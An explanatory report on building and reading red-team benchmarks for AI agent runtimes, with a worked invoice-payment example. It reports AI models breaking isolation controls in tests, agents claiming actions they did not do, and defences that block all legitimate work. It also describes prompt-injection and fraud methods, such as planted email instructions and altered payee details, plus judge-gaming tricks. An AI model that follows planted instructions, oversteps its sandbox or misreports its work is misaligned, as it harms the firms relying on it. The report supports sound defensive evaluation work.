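# Red-Team Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Runtimes: How They Are Built, What They Should Cover and What a Pass Shows

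## What is an AI runtime, and what does it mean to red-team one?

An AI runtime is the software that runs an AI model in use. A language model only takes in text and produces text. The runtime gathers the input, turns some of the output into actions, such as sending an email or querying a database, and can refuse to carry out an action. Red-teaming a runtime means testing it by attacking it as an adversary would. A red-team benchmark is a repeatable set of attacks, with scenarios to run them in and rules for deciding which ones succeeded. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that companies often advertise new AI products as red-teamed before release. A benchmark score is a simple way to make that claim, but how much it should reassure anyone depends on which attacks the testers tried and how well the defenders already knew them.

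An AI assistant in the accounts department of an imaginary building firm reads the firm's email and the invoices that suppliers attach, looks suppliers up in a database, and can pay bills from the firm's bank account. A bookkeeper types requests to it in plain English. Attacks on such systems are real. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign that sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. To a human reader, the messages looked like ordinary invoice fraud, but they also carried hidden instructions for any AI agent (a model that a runtime lets act over many steps) with access to the mailbox.

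### What "runtime" covers

Writers use the word "runtime" loosely. In *A Policy-Driven Runtime Layer for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), the "agent runtime" is a layer between the developer's framework and the engine that serves the model. It mostly improves performance, for instance by ranking which cached data to evict. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the whole layer around the model a "harness" and note that the term has no settled definition. They divide the harness into eight components, one of which, the "execution runtime", handles checkpoints, retries and timeouts.

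In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the definition closest to the one that matters for security. They audited the source code of an agent that runs on its user's own machine, and they use "agent runtime" to mean the whole pipeline between input and action: the code that builds the prompt, parses the model's reply, dispatches tool calls, writes to memory and checks permissions. This report uses "AI runtime" in that broad sense and also includes filters and human approval steps. An evaluation harness is different from a runtime. It wraps an agent to test it, whereas an agent's harness wraps a model to make it act (*Harness Engineering*, 2026).

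The layer deserves its own name because the same model can behave very differently in two runtimes. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another. Safety results can also change with the runtime. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company then built an evaluation of how readily its models attack computers outside the scope of their task. Gertler and colleagues report OpenAI's preliminary finding that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran in a production harness with its system prompt instead of the research set-up. This is only one evaluation, but the result makes it hard to treat a safety score as a property of the model alone.

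### One payment, step by step

The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice. The runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the bookkeeper's request. The model replies with a proposed tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it proposes searching the mailbox. The search doesn't run until the runtime has parsed the proposal and checked that the assistant is allowed to search the mailbox. The runtime then runs the search and adds the result to the context.

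The context now contains an email from outside the firm, with an invoice for £4,200. The model reads it and proposes a second call, to pay £4,200 to the account on the invoice. The runtime checks whether the assistant may make payments at all, whether the supplier is on the approved list, and whether the sum is large enough to need a person's approval. If the call passes, the runtime sends the order to the bank, adds the bank's confirmation to the context and logs the event. The model then tells the bookkeeper that the firm has paid the bill.

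He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a paper on training agents to resist attacks, write this loop compactly. In a lightly simplified version of their notation, the model at step t reads

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where s is the system prompt, u the user's task, each a an earlier action of the model, and each o an observation, which is whatever a tool sent back. The developer writes s and the bookkeeper writes u. Outsiders can write into the o's, and the model reads everything as one sequence.

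*Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that strictly separates proposing an action from executing it. The model only proposes actions, and the surrounding application authorises them. *Metis* (2026) likewise requires the permission decision to come before any effect. Zhang and colleagues show how easily ordinary programming faults undo these safeguards. For example, a loader may run a plug-in's set-up code before the permission check, or a parser may strip out the model's refusal and pass on the rest. The assembled system can be unsafe even when each part does its own job correctly.

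Safety components sit at several points along this path.

| Component | Where it sits | In the accounts assistant | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Inside the model | The model tends to disregard orders that turn up in a supplier's email | Wording that the training did not prepare it for |
| Input filter | Between retrieved data and the model | A classifier scans each email for text addressed to an AI | Rephrased instructions |
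| Output filter | Between the model and whoever receives its output | A scanner stops replies that contain bank credentials | The same information in another form |
| Tool permissions | Between a proposed call and its execution | The assistant may pay approved suppliers but may not add new ones | Harm done through permitted calls |
| Data-flow rules | Across the whole run | An account number from an email cannot become a payee unless the supplier database holds the same number | False entries already in the database |
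| Human approval | Before calls with large consequences | The financial controller confirms payments above £5,000 | Smaller payments, or a fake good enough to fool the controller |

The two filters are guardrails, components that screen text or actions and may block them. Tool permissions and data-flow rules are structural defences, which limit what the assistant can do regardless of the attacker's text. Trained behaviour, unlike either, is a tendency that makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out.

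Most permissions apply to one call at a time, so they can fail to prevent harm caused by a sequence of calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send messages outside the company. Each call is legitimate, but the two in sequence leak the documents. Approval rules fail in a similar way when they cover a particular action and the agent achieves the same effect through a different one. If the firm requires approval for large payments but not for edits to a supplier's stored bank details, an attacker can get the details changed and receive next month's routine payment.

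The log comes last in the path and does not prevent anything by itself. *Metis* describes its execution trace as a record for auditing what the runtime did, and explicitly not as proof that the model's reasoning was sound. A log can still help a defender respond before an attack succeeds, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the failed ones leave entries.

This assistant is safety-critical because it is connected to the bank. Engineers use the term for systems whose failure can cause serious or irreversible harm, and a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recall. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or leak data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,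 advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The main attacks on the model work through text. They differ in who writes it and whose rules it breaks.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around a restriction set by the model's developer. For example, a dishonest bookkeeper might try to talk the model into forging a supplier's invoice, which it has been trained to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application. If the system prompt requires a purchase order for every payment, the bookkeeper might type a message meant to make the model ignore that rule. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes both as "direct prompting attacks". The two overlap, since one way to jailbreak a model is to override its system prompt.

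In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in data that the assistant will read while doing its job, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter something the model will take in. If the assistant reads email, anyone who can send it an email has this ability.

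NIST traces the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is misleading, because developers can submit database queries in a way that stops the engine from ever treating the form's contents as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so there is nowhere to add that separation, and he suspects that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He prefers the older idea of the "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and not using a language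 model for the job if the remaining risk is intolerable.

Refusal works as a defence against a jailbreak because the whole request is illegitimate, but He and colleagues explain that it works badly against indirect injection. If the timber supplier's real invoice arrives in the same email thread as a planted instruction, an assistant that refuses to continue prevents the theft but leaves the supplier unpaid. The assistant has to ignore the planted instruction and still pay the invoice.

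Such attacks now occur outside research settings. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. Three months earlier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

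### Red-teaming, benchmarks and regression tests

Red-teaming began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts. In its original form, it is an open-ended search for failures. Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on that experience. In one operation, the team used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions, used a second injection to generate a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private data. A fixed list of test prompts would not have contained that chain, because the later steps depended on what the first one revealed.

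One of the paper's eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking." A benchmark measures predefined kinds of harm and lets testers compare two systems, or two versions of one system, using the same attacks and rules. A red team takes far more human effort per finding but can discover harms that no benchmark yet covers. Its findings often become material for new benchmarks.

A red team might spend two weeks on the accounts assistant and find that the model trusts anything in a forwarded thread. That finding doesn't include a failure rate. A benchmark would turn it into, say, fifty scenarios with different suppliers and sums, run each several times, and report how often the money went to the wrong place. A regression test is narrower still. After the developer fixes the fault, the test reruns the known cases at every release to check that the fault hasn't returned. Anthropic's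 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts the expected pass rate of a regression suite at nearly 100%, and describes how tests of what an agent can do "graduate" into such a suite once the agent passes most of them. The same set of attacks can therefore start as a benchmark and later become a regression test. A perfect score on the regression test is useful evidence that the known faults haven't returned, but people tend to think it shows more than that.

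### The attacker's knowledge and the score

Every test rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers trace this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machinery, so long as the key remains secret. A paper by He and colleagues applies the rule to agents. Its attacker knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence mechanism and may query the agent repeatedly, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task, the model's weights or the environment the agent runs in. For the building firm, this means assuming that the fraudster knows about the £5,000 limit and may have bought the same filter to practise on. The firm can replace a leaked password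 in minutes, but it would have to rebuild the system to replace a leaked design.

A static attack is one whose author fixed it before seeing the defence under test. An adaptive attack responds to that defence, but the term has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers generally mean an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, while security researchers mean one who tries an attack, watches the result and revises. To distinguish these, He and colleagues propose the terms "defence-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". Either can occur without the other. A fraudster who has heard about the approval limit and sends a single invoice for £4,900 is defence-adaptive. One who knows nothing about the firm's controls but sends forty variants and keeps the version that gets paid is iterative-adaptive. A benchmark described as including "adaptive attacks" may test only one kind.

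The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. Over N trials,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ Φᵢ

where Φᵢ is 1 if the attack in trial i succeeded and 0 if it failed. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, assigns that 1 or 0. For an agent, the judge should look at more than the conversation. Anthropic separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome: an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the accounts case the outcome is in the bank's records.

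ASR is hard to interpret without utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, because an assistant that froze at every email would have an ASR of 0% but be useless. He et al. measure utility both on clean inputs (benign utility) and during attacks (utility under attack). Suppose the assistant faces 200 attacked runs, pays the fraudster in 12 and pays the genuine invoice in 150. Its ASR is 6% and its utility under attack is 75%. The two counts can overlap because the assistant may pay both in the same run.

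An ASR also depends on what counts as one trial. If a single planted email succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one success. The same assistant would therefore have an ASR of 5% on a benchmark that scores each email separately and about 64% on one that gives the attacker twenty attempts per scenario.

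## How is a red-team benchmark built?

Before writing any attacks, a benchmark builder decides who the attacker is, what job the system should be doing, where the attacker can write and what must not happen. The builder then writes the attacks, sets up an environment to run them in, chooses a judge and metrics, and adds some harmless cases to check that the system still works. Each of these choices can change the final score, and readers can't tell from the score alone which choices the builder made.

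### One complete test case

A full test case for the building firm's accounts assistant starts with the threat model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts attackers into five classes: outsiders who talk to the agent as users, people who control content it reads, suppliers of compromised components, insiders, and people who have taken over a service the agent trusts. The attacker in this case is a fraudster in the second class, who can email the firm and knows how the assistant works, including the £5,000 approval limit, but can't access the supplier database.

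The attacker's knowledge of the system can change the result considerably. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted messages that addressed the agent's model and its user in different ways. A message with neutral forms of address succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using both correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but calling the model by the wrong name cut it to 23.7%. A benchmark whose attacks make wrong guesses like this will make the system look safer than it is.

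In the legitimate task from before, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice, for £4,200. The benchmark's builder also writes down a sequence of tool calls that completes the task: search the mailbox, read the invoice, look up the supplier and pay. This sequence shows which data the assistant has to read. If the attacker's text is anywhere else, the assistant may pass only because it never saw the attack.

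The fraudster therefore writes into the email thread that contains the invoice, and the genuine invoice has to stay intact beside the planted text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the injection overwrites the bill. No agent could then complete the payment, so the benchmark records a loss of utility that it caused itself. An outsider must also be able to reach the place where the text is planted. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, object to an AgentDojo case in which the attack sits in the main text of a harmless person's own website. Their benchmark puts the attack in an advertising banner, since anyone can buy one.

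The benchmark should define the forbidden outcome as a fact about the bank and the database. Here, the outcome is that money goes to any account other than the one on record for the timber supplier, or that the account on record changes. The second condition catches a fraudster who waits for next month's payment. Whether the assistant admits what it did doesn't matter here, because the money is gone either way. By contrast, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count most attacks as successful only if the agent also hides them from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the action in roughly half of those, so the stricter definition cuts its attack success rate by about half.

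Next, the builder assembles the attack set. Each attack fills the same slot in the email thread, and the set should vary the attack strategy as well as the wording. Before using the set, the builder gives the assistant the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from the bookkeeper, to check that the goal is achievable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check of this kind in AgentDojo. For a runtime, the builder should run the check with permissions and filters switched off. An assistant that can't operate the payment tool will never complete a theft, and the builder needs to distinguish that from a permission rule blocking the payment.

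The environment consists of a fake mailbox, supplier database and bank, which the test software resets before every run. The tools are ordinary functions that read and change the data in these systems. Some benchmarks save effort by having a language model simulate the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid this because an injection might fool the simulator as well as the agent.

The judge is a pair of short programs that compare the records before and after the run. One checks for a single new payment of £4,200 to the supplier's recorded account, and the other checks for the forbidden outcome, a payment to the fraudster. A run can end in four ways: the assistant pays the supplier, the fraudster, both or nobody. The metrics count how often each ending occurs over many runs.

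Finally, the builder adds harmless controls, which are versions of the thread that contain no attack.

| Version of the email thread | Correct behaviour | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice only | Pay £4,200 to the recorded account | The assistant can't do the job |
| Invoice and a planted instruction | Pay the supplier and do nothing else | Theft, or freezing under attack |
| Invoice and the supplier's request to quote an order number | Pay, and quote the number | The assistant ignores every instruction in an email |
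| Invoice and a colleague's warning about fraud against AI assistants | Pay as usual | A filter reacts to vocabulary |

Only the second row is an attack. Without the others, a filter that deletes every email mentioning a payment would get full marks.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, built AgentDojo in much the same way, and it is still a common test bed. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

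AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each stores its state as a set of software objects, such as the workspace's inbox, calendar and cloud drive. Some fields in this state are placeholders for attack text.

A user task consists of a request in plain language, a utility function that checks whether the agent fulfilled it, and a reference sequence of tool calls. An injection task has the same structure, but with the attacker's goal in place of the request and a security function that checks whether the attacker achieved it. The attack is a separate piece of code that takes the goal and returns text for each placeholder. This separation lets a researcher change the attack or the defence without changing the tasks.

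One pair in the banking suite closely resembles the invoice case. The user asks the agent to pay the December bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo uses the reference sequence to determine which tools the agent will need, puts the attack text into what those tools return, and lets the agent run until it stops. The two functions then check the outcome. Both are deterministic, so the same final state always gets the same verdict.

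Within each suite, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task.

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The figures for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections. At least part of the growth came from a US government adaptation, *agentdojo inspect*, whose new workspace tasks on mass data theft were later added to AgentDojo. Two papers can therefore both report an "ASR on AgentDojo" from different sets of tests. Pairing also makes it easy to produce many cases from few attacker goals, and the original 629 cases contain only 27 such goals.

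AgentDojo reports three metrics: benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate (ASR). It measures the first over user tasks and the other two over pairs of a user task and an injection task. When researchers run several attacks on each pair, they can also count the attacker as successful on that pair if any of them works, which models an attacker who always picks the most effective attack for each pair.

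Papers can differ in how they count utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as completing the task "without any adversarial side effects", which would exclude a run that pays both the supplier and the thief. *SecOPD* describes the metrics as not mutually exclusive, so such a run could count towards both utility and ASR. Anyone comparing two papers needs to know which rule each applied.

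In the original tests, GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 48%, but it varied widely by suite. It was 92% in the Slack suite, perhaps because the attacker there controls a large part of what the tools return. A full security run on GPT-4o cost about $35, which helps explain why so many papers use the benchmark.

### HarmBench and AgentDyn

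A jailbreak benchmark needs fewer parts. In Mazeika, Phan and colleagues' *HarmBench* (2024), the attacker is the user, so the benchmark needs no legitimate task to protect and no third-party data to hide an instruction in. *HarmBench* starts from 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a particular piece of disinformation. An attack method turns each behaviour into prompts, each of which counts as one trial. The model answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer exhibits the behaviour.

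HarmBench's main aim was to make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and showed that the permitted length of the model's answer alone could change ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. They also set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbade attackers and defenders to tune on the test set. The design suits questions about what a model will write, but is much less useful for testing whether a runtime will make a payment, because it leaves out most of the components involved.

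AgentDyn keeps AgentDojo's structure but changes the tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan based on what it finds. In the rest, a defence can do well by making the agent stick to a plan made at the start. AgentDojo's environments also contain few legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence can safely make the agent ignore all third-party instructions. Real websites contain many useful ones, such as a request to log in before paying.

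AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks. Pairing them within each of three suites (shopping, GitHub and daily life) gives 560 cases. In each user task, the agent encounters at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more applications. The user tasks vary in how open-ended they are. *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on both benchmarks, sorts them by how much the request leaves unspecified and classes 18 of the 60 as fully specified.

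By default, both benchmarks use one generic attack template, which tells the agent that an important message takes priority. Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models, and say they are mainly interested in whether defended agents remain useful.

### Turning a competition into a fixed set

Human attackers are a good source of variety. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large public competitions with government institutes and AI developers and made a benchmark from each.

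*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first. Over a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000 succeeded. The organisers filtered the successes with a stricter model judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. These 4,700 attacks make up the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840, so almost every model must have had several attacks that passed the filter in almost every scenario.

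Dziemian and colleagues report on the second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which dealt only with indirect injection. Its 41 scenarios cover agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

| | ART | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
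| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Most attacks kept per model and scenario | 5 | 9 |
| Attacks in the fixed set | 4,700 | 2,679 |

Success rates from the competition and the fixed set measure different things. In the Arena, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, generally after seeing how the agent had responded, and counting only these gives a rate of 12.8%. Both rates include attacks that failed while people were experimenting. The fixed sets contain only attacks that have already worked on at least one system, so they represent an attacker who starts with a library of such attacks.

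In ART, one query was enough for such an attacker to make an agent break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten queries, the share approached 100% for most models, and within 100, nearly every agent had failed in nearly every scenario. The ten-query figure is probably the most relevant for the accounts assistant, since a fraudster can easily send ten emails.

The Arena's threat model favours the attacker in other ways. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action to trigger, though each attack got only one turn, with no chance to escalate. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any filters that normally surround their models, so the published rates describe models with much of the runtime removed. To test its own runtime, a firm would have to replay the attacks with its filters, permissions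 and approval steps in place.

### The model that supplied the attacks

Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 selected attacks on all 13 competition models and two others. They grouped the results by the model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Source of the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
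| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |

Attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, but the few that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded against many other models. ART shows the same pattern with an earlier generation of models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome heavy safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

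A benchmark builder sets the difficulty by choosing which models the attacks are taken from. Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, 2.5% on the full set and at least 50% on the attacks that had already succeeded against it. The full set leans towards easy attacks because weak models supplied more successful attacks to sample from. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 only 44.

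The mix can also change rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the most vulnerable model in the competition, with an attack success rate of 8.5%. On the fixed set, its rate was 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%.

Keeping only the hardest attacks, those that succeeded against Opus 4.5, would leave most scenarios without any attack, because participants broke that model in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the main competition. The set would also contain only 44 attacks. The researchers replayed each of these once per model, and many attacks failed on replay even against the model they had originally beaten. It would be better to keep the wide mix and report results separately for each source model, as the transfer table does.

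The choice of which attacks to publish also introduces bias. Gray Swan has released 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. A developer who tests one of those closed models on the public attacks should expect a nearly perfect score, because the attacks that worked on it were left out.

### Judges and their mistakes

A programmatic judge inspects tool calls or stored records, while a model judge uses a language model to assess the conversation. A program is clearly better when the forbidden outcome is a payment, because it costs almost nothing to run and attack text cannot manipulate it. A model judge reads the same kind of text that fooled the agent, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a very effective injection might hijack the judge too. The Arena needs a model judge to decide whether the agent's reply hides the attack, so the organisers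 remove the attacker's text from the transcript first.

Grading programs also make mistakes, usually because a rule is too narrow. One AgentDojo injection task asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Its attack success rate on GPT-4o was 0% because the security function counts the attack as successful only if the agent does both. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two, which would still harm the user.

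Participants competing for prize money also look for loopholes. In an ART scenario where the agent's rules forbade it to speak French, one participant had it repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. In another, the attack was supposed to count only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin. One participant convinced it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the high price seem fair. The automated judges accepted both attacks, although neither met the intended criteria.

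With model judges, the verdict can depend heavily on which judge the researcher picks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It used only small models as judges and targets, so the problem may be less severe with stronger judges.

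False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

reported ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose that 1% of attacks on the accounts assistant work, and that the judge detects 90% of real thefts but wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The reported ASR is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. A judge that seems competent can therefore roughly triple the apparent risk of a strong system, while barely changing the score of a weak one.

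Repeated attempts make this worse. If the same judge scores 100 failed attacks and its errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it will mark at least one as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best may have a higher ASR only because they are good at finding the judge's errors.

Mazeika and colleagues test each classifier on difficult cases before relying on it, including answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and random harmless paragraphs. Dehghantanha advises never letting the system under test grade itself, using deterministic checks where possible, and having people review a 10–20% sample of the automatic verdicts.

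### Why ASR needs utility beside it

Few developers would build a runtime that refuses everything on purpose, but several published defences come close to it on AgentDyn. These are the results of Li and colleagues with GPT-4o as the underlying model:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
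| ProtectAI detector, which screens tool outputs | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter, which selects the permitted tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT, which plans in advance but can revise | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ranking defenses by attack success rate (ASR) alone would put CaMeL first and the ProtectAI detector close behind, but neither would pay the timber supplier. The detector cannot distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it blocks both. Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start but turn out to be essential later.

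Tool Filter's result also shows how much a defence's scores depend on the benchmark's tasks. On AgentDojo, Tool Filter had an ASR of 7.5% and a utility under attack of 56%, which made it one of the better defences in the original paper. A detector in that paper had nearly the same ASR, 8%, but a utility of only 21%. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter's ASR is even lower, but the agent using it completes only about one task in twenty.

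*AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because the defence requires extensive policies written for each suite. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zeros to its fixed program, which can't adapt when a task takes an unexpected turn. The zeros are strong evidence that CaMeL doesn't work on such tasks off the shelf, but weaker evidence about what it could do after an engineer spent a week fitting it to a particular firm.

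A model can also appear secure because it is less capable. In the original AgentDojo tests, Command R+ had an ASR of just 0.95%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even after accepting them. If a firm replaced such a model with a more capable one, its ASR might rise even though nothing else in the runtime had changed.

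Utility scores can penalise agents for asking appropriate questions. Agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which counted as failing the task, so Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking. That is reasonable for comparing defences, but in an accounts office, asking the financial controller about an odd payment may be the right response. A benchmark for a runtime used there needs a simulated controller who can answer, and should count unnecessary questions separately from failed payments.

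## Which attacks should a benchmark cover?

InjecAgent, an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection, has 1,054 test cases. It combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, and in every case the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases with its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. The catalogue distinguishes twelve kinds of system or component, such as browser agents, memory stores and plug-ins. By its mapping, InjecAgent covers three of the twelve, and adding more cases built the same way would not increase that number.

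A system that resists one kind of attack may not resist the others. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, indirect injection and breaking rules to reach a target. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another. The study used only four benchmarks, and they differ in method as well as subject. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a system that scores well against planted emails will also score well against poisoned memory.

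### Five ways in which attacks differ

A benchmark that covers many attacks may still vary them in only one respect. InjecAgent includes many attacker goals but only one entry point, meaning the place where the attacker's material enters the runtime. For the accounts assistant, the entry point could be the bookkeeper's own message, an invoice, a database result, a saved note, a message from another agent, an installed plug-in, or an image such as a scanned delivery slip.

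Attacks also differ in strategy. Two emails that claim to come from the finance director use the same strategy, even if they are worded differently. An email that presents the theft as a correction to the supplier's records uses a different strategy.

Dehghantanha lists seven attacker goals, which range from leaking data to "denial of cash", or running up the victim's bills. Some, such as gaining extra privileges, mainly enable later attacks. In an accounts office, altering a parameter is probably the goal that most needs its own tests. The assistant pays the right invoice on the right day, and every step looks normal except for one account number. Sabotage and denial of service need tests too, because an attacker may want to stop the firm from paying anyone.

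An attack's persistence matters as much as the attacker's knowledge of the system. Dehghantanha's survey records where each type of attack can leave something behind, such as a document index, the agent's memory, an access token or a software update channel. A planted email may have only one chance to work, but a false account number in the assistant's saved notes has another chance every month. Finally, an attack can consist of a single message or build up over weeks.

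Seven entry points, five goals, two levels of persistence and two lengths give 140 combinations, before any variation in strategy. Many of them make no sense for a given system, and a benchmark shouldn't try to cover them all. The grid is useful because it shows builders which combinations their benchmark doesn't cover.

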